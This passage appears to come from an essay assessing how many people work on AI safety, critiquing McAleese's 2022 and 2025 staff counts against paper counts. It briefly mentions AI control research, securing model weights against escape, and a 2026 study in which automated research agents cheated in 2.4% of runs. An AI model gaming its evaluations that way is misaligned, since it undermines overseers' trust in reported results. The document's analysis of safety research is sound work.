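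But the 30% figure is too high, because the 2025 list includes 20 technical groups that McAleese had not listed in 2022, although they already existed according to his own founding dates. These groups had 143 people in 2025, including 20 FTEs at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 12 in David Bau's interpretability group. On the other hand, the 2022 list includes 80 "other" people, mostly independent researchers, trainees and students, and the 2025 list has almost no one of this kind.

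It is fairer to compare the same organizations in both years. For each organization, the middle column of the table below uses McAleese's 2022 estimate if he made one and the organization's 2025 size if he didn't. It leaves out the "other" rows.

| FTEs | 2022, as McAleese counted | 2022, same organizations as 2025 | 2025 | Growth from his count | Growth for the same organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
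| Technical | 277 | 340 | 604 | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Other | 86 | 204 | 489 | 5.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Total | 363 | 544 | 1,093 | 3.0-fold | 2.0-fold |

The staff roughly doubled rather than tripled, so part of the apparent growth came from counting more groups. Twofold is a minimum, because the groups missing from the 2022 count were probably smaller then than in 2025. If they were half their 2025 size, the 2022 total would be about 410 and the growth 2.7-fold. Technical staff grew 1.8-fold, or 21% a year, so McAleese's fitted rate may be about right for them, though partly by luck.

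Counting more broadly affects the totals most outside technical research. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and explicitly excluded bias. In 2025 he included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, at 15 FTEs each. Both focus on harms that AI already causes, and both existed in 2022, when he left them out.

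He also changed how he counted individual organizations. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, he settled on 4 people in 2022, after commenters objected that few of its researchers focused on safety, but counted 25 in 2025. Someone who works there told him that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant, or about 6.

McAleese also notes that 45 researchers had the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and more than 300 had it in 2025. People choose these tags themselves, so this is a label-based count. The count grew nearly sevenfold, while the same non-technical organizations grew 2.4-fold.

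### Other errors, up and down

McAleese probably undercounted safety staff at the large companies. He estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One commenter was surprised that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were so low, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that his estimates could be too low.

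Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, supports the commenters. Under the heading "some names", it lists 29 people at Google DeepMind and 17 at OpenAI. Some of them may not work on safety full-time, but these partial lists are about as long as the count that is meant to be complete, which should be longer. The survey also estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of all employees at five large companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

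McAleese also missed people outside safety organizations. He accepts that his count leaves out researchers who split the year between ordinary work on language models and alignment, and academics who work on safety without using the name. Another commenter noticed that each new count raised the figures for earlier years, as if McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field all along. The commenter reasoned that if this continues, the 2025 count is 50% to 100% too low. McAleese attributed the revisions to his longer list and his new assumption about past sizes.

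Other errors inflate the count. The list gives 20 FTEs to the training program MATS and 18 to Constellation, a Berkeley center where staff from many safety groups work. Some of these people probably run programs or appear elsewhere on the list. McAleese also entered Apart Research twice, which he corrected after a commenter noticed.

The printed totals are also slightly wrong. The technical table gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629, so the printed total seems to be left over from before the correction. Subtracting three groups that have closed leaves 604. For other staff, the text gives 49 organizations and 500 FTEs, but the table gives 45 and 489. The errors in the staff totals are 3% or less, far smaller than the uncertainty about who belongs on the list.

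### What the technical staff work on

McAleese put each technical organization into one category. The table shows his total 2025 estimate for each category, the 2022 figure for the same organizations, and a weight of 1 for direct work on mass harm, m for work that helps in part, or 0 for the rest.

| Category | 2022 | 2025 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| AI control | 12 | 11 | 1 |
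| Theory and other small agendas | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 152 | 190 | m |
| Interpretability | 32 | 122 | m |
| Language model safety | 70 | 82 | m |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 36 | 29 | m |
| AI security | 3 | 21 | m |
| Everything else | 15 | 29 | m |
| Total | 340 | 604 | |

The work aimed most directly at catastrophe grew from 32 FTEs in 2022 to 131 in 2025, and evaluation accounts for all of the increase. The evaluation row consists of Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical FTEs, and the nonprofits METR (31) and Apollo Research (19). The other work with a weight of 1 went from 32 FTEs to 31. The zero for evaluation in 2022 is a little too low, because METR began as a small project inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Still, research on how to test models for danger has clearly grown far more than research on how to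 contain them or on the theory of advanced agents.

McAleese assigns each organization to a single category, which is a crude way to sort people. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including ones for AI control, dangerous capabilities, moderation and model welfare. The largest category, "miscellaneous", includes scalable oversight, robustness and jailbreaks, so its 190 people, nearly a third of the technical staff, are hard to weight. If half of them worked directly on mass harm, the weighted total for 2025 would rise by about 70 when m is 0.25.

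The categories also describe organizations as they were in 2025. Redwood Research is listed under "AI control", but in 2022 it was training a filter to catch violence in stories, work that would have been given the weight m. Using that weight for Redwood would lower the 2022 figure for direct work from 32 to 20.

Arb Research sorted the field by agenda instead of by organization, so people at the large companies appear under the problems they work on.

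| Agenda | Estimated FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Control | 5–50 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 10–50 |
| Filtering training data | 10–50 |
| Filters and monitors around a finished model | 100 or more |
| Artificial training data for alignment | 50–150 |
| Adjusting models through their outputs | more than 500 "in some sense" |

These estimates are very rough, since Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and the top of some ranges is ten times the bottom. They can't be added up, because the same researchers appear under several agendas. The survey deliberately leaves out misuse, so people who test whether models help with weapons are largely missing. Its range for control includes McAleese's figure of 11, but the survey also lists control researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute,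 whom he put in other categories.

The last row of the table shows how much the total depends on what counts as safety work. It covers the teams at most large companies that train finished models to behave as their developers want. Adding 500 such people to McAleese's technical count would nearly double it. But much of what these teams do is product work that companies would have paid for anyway.

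### A low, a middle and a high total

Weighting the non-technical staff is harder because McAleese's categories for them, such as "research" and "advocacy", don't show which harms people work on. The table below instead sorts his organizations by their main concern. Readers may want to classify some of them differently.

| Main concern | Organizations | 2022 | 2025 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
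| Catastrophic risk | The 25 not named below, of which the largest are the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and the policy staff of the AI Security Institute (25) | 68 | 226 | 1 |
| Broad or unclear | European AI Office, Leverhulme Centre, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Epoch AI, The Future Society, AI Objectives Institute, Center for Long-Term AI, policy staff at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, Simon Institute, China AI Safety and Development Association, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Encode AI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Cosmos Institute, AI Whistleblower Initiative, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, AI Standards Labs | 106 | 233 | m |
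| Present harms | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each year's low, middle and high totals are the sum of technical and non-technical staff, with m set to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 respectively.

| Weighted FTEs (rounded) | Low (m = 0.1) | Middle (m = 0.25) | High (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, 2022 | 63 | 109 | 186 |
| Technical, 2025 | 178 | 249 | 368 |
| All staff, 2022 | 141 | 204 | 307 |
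| All staff, 2025 | 428 | 534 | 710 |
| Growth, all staff | 3.0-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.3-fold |

The equivalent of roughly 430 to 710 people worked on catastrophic risk in 2025, and 180 to 370 of them did technical research. The total grew by 32% to 45% a year after 2022. Growth was fastest under the lowest value of m, because that column depends most on evaluation and on the governance groups founded since 2022.

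Some of the choices behind these totals matter more than others.

- Fifteen university groups have 130 of the technical FTEs, and most professors' groups also work on other subjects. Removing all 130 would lower the 2025 totals by only 13, 33 and 65, because every one of these groups has the weight m.
- Adding 500 people who train finished models at companies, also at m, would raise the 2025 totals by 50, 125 and 250. Nobody has a matching figure for 2022, so their effect on growth is unknown.
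- The governance rows include campaigners, such as the 20 FTEs at Pause AI. Anyone who wants to count only research should use the technical rows.
- If the groups missing from the 2022 list were half their 2025 size in 2022, growth would be 3.0- to 3.8-fold.

The weighted totals are probably too low, since McAleese missed people at companies and universities. These omissions could make growth look faster or slower than it was, depending on whether he missed a larger share of people in 2022 or in 2025.

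### Why papers grew faster than staff

Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold increase. Over those two years, technical staff would have grown only about 1.5-fold at 21% a year, or about twofold at 45% a year.

Higher productivity can't explain this gap. At 21% annual growth, McAleese's figures imply about 410 technical FTEs in 2023, so the number of safety papers per person would have risen from 0.4 to 2.1 in two years. Researchers don't become five times as productive that quickly, and the coding agents that might eventually make this possible were still new in 2025. Many people on McAleese's list also rarely submit to conferences.

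The mismatch is clearer within single subjects. About 417 of Silva's papers from 2025 are on interpretability or monitoring, while McAleese lists 122 interpretability FTEs. That would be more than three conference papers per FTE in one year, so most of the authors must work elsewhere. The opposite is true of evaluation, where McAleese lists 100 FTEs but Silva found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluation in six years. The website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which also covers preprints and forum posts, lists 6 papers on weapons and 13 on models' ability to act alone for a single year. Head counts and conference papers therefore cover different people as well as different amounts of work.

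The most likely explanation is that most safety papers come from people who work on safety part of the time. Roytburg and Miller's collection has about three authors per paper, and most of them appear only once. At the same ratio, the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 would have had about 4,100 authors. If each spent a tenth of the year on safety, their work would add up to 410 FTEs, most of which McAleese's count would miss. This estimate is rough because Roytburg and Miller's papers span six years and include ethics.

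Many of these authors have probably switched from other problems, at least for one paper. A professor who switches can publish at a safety-focused conference track within a year, but appears on McAleese's list only if the whole research group becomes known for safety. In a 2024 comment on a forum post about the older figure of 400 people, McAleese wrote that he suspected safety research in universities had grown faster than new organizations, so the real number could be much higher than his count. His suspicion fits the paper counts.

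Part of the gap comes from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 1.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023. Safety papers would have risen from 160 to about 300 even if their share had stayed the same. Researchers who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots also entered Silva's count without adding anyone to the field, but nobody knows how many switched.

McAleese counted a total of 90 technical FTEs at the four largest companies he undercounted. Tripling that figure would add 180 people to his 2025 total, an increase of about 30%. The growth rate would hardly change if he undercounted them just as badly in 2023.

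The growth in papers is therefore a poor guide to the growth in dedicated staff. Paper counts reflect how many researchers do some work on safety, and a student's single paper on jailbreaks counts as much as one from a team that has spent a year on a difficult problem.

### Borrowed engineers and automated researchers

Two developments in 2026 make the next count harder. First, companies can move many people into safety-related work for a short time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, after the company concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old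 jobs.

A headcount in May 2026 could have shown Anthropic with nearly five times the 40 safety staff that McAleese estimated, while one in August would have missed most of the change. Counting time worked over the year avoids this problem. If the 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, they contributed 25 to 38 full-time equivalents for the year.

Those FTEs would need weights too. Restricting access to a model's files and blocking outgoing traffic from the computers that run it make it harder for someone to steal the model or for the model to escape, so this work deserves a weight of at least m. Work on privacy and on keeping the service running has little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic doesn't say how the engineers divided their time. They did change what they were working on, so this was a temporary switch rather than relabeling.

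AI agents now also do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained small models and tried to raise scores on several safety tests without damaging general ability. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

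To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each and averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

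The result matters for a head count because agents are much cheaper than researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers used for training, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours on each of ten problems is at most 2,400 hours, or about $9,600, the price of 64 hours of a researcher's time. If agent hours counted like human hours, those few days of work would count as more than one FTE, and a company could multiply its "safety staff" by renting more computers.

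Agents' hours shouldn't be added to people's for now. The agents did well, but at a task with clear scores. The title of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's blog post on the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader than the claim in their paper, which is limited to "well-characterized" failures. In the paper, they contrast such failures with problems like scalable oversight, where nobody can easily check the answer. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers at a harder problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. That problem is closer to the oversight of advanced AI, though it too gave the agents a score to improve.

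Both studies date from 2026, so automated research can't explain the rise in papers up to 2025. It could widen the gap between the number of papers and the number of staff from now on.

### How to count

A count that avoided most of these errors would take five steps.

1. **Fix the definition.** Write down which harms count as catastrophic and which kinds of work get each weight. Do this before looking at any organization, and keep the wording for every later count.
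2. **List teams.** Record each team separately, so that a company's interpretability researchers and its moderators don't share a row. Search universities and companies as well as organizations with "safety" in their names, and ask teams for their size when their websites don't give it. Count months worked, so that a borrowed engineer adds a quarter of an FTE for three months. Record the hours and cost of AI agents in a separate column.
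3. **Have two people code the agendas.** Both should read a sample of each team's recent work, with names and introductions removed, and assign the weights independently. Publish how often they agreed, and the cases they disagreed on. Mixed groups can have their time divided between weights.
4. **Apply the same rules to the base year.** Use archived team pages and old publications to find each team's size and agenda in, say, 2022, instead of projecting today's staff backward. Whenever a new count turns up a team that already existed in 2022, add it to the 2022 total too.
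5. **Publish the range.** Give low, middle and high totals for both years and the growth under each, along with the full list, so that readers who disagree about a team can move it and add up the result themselves.
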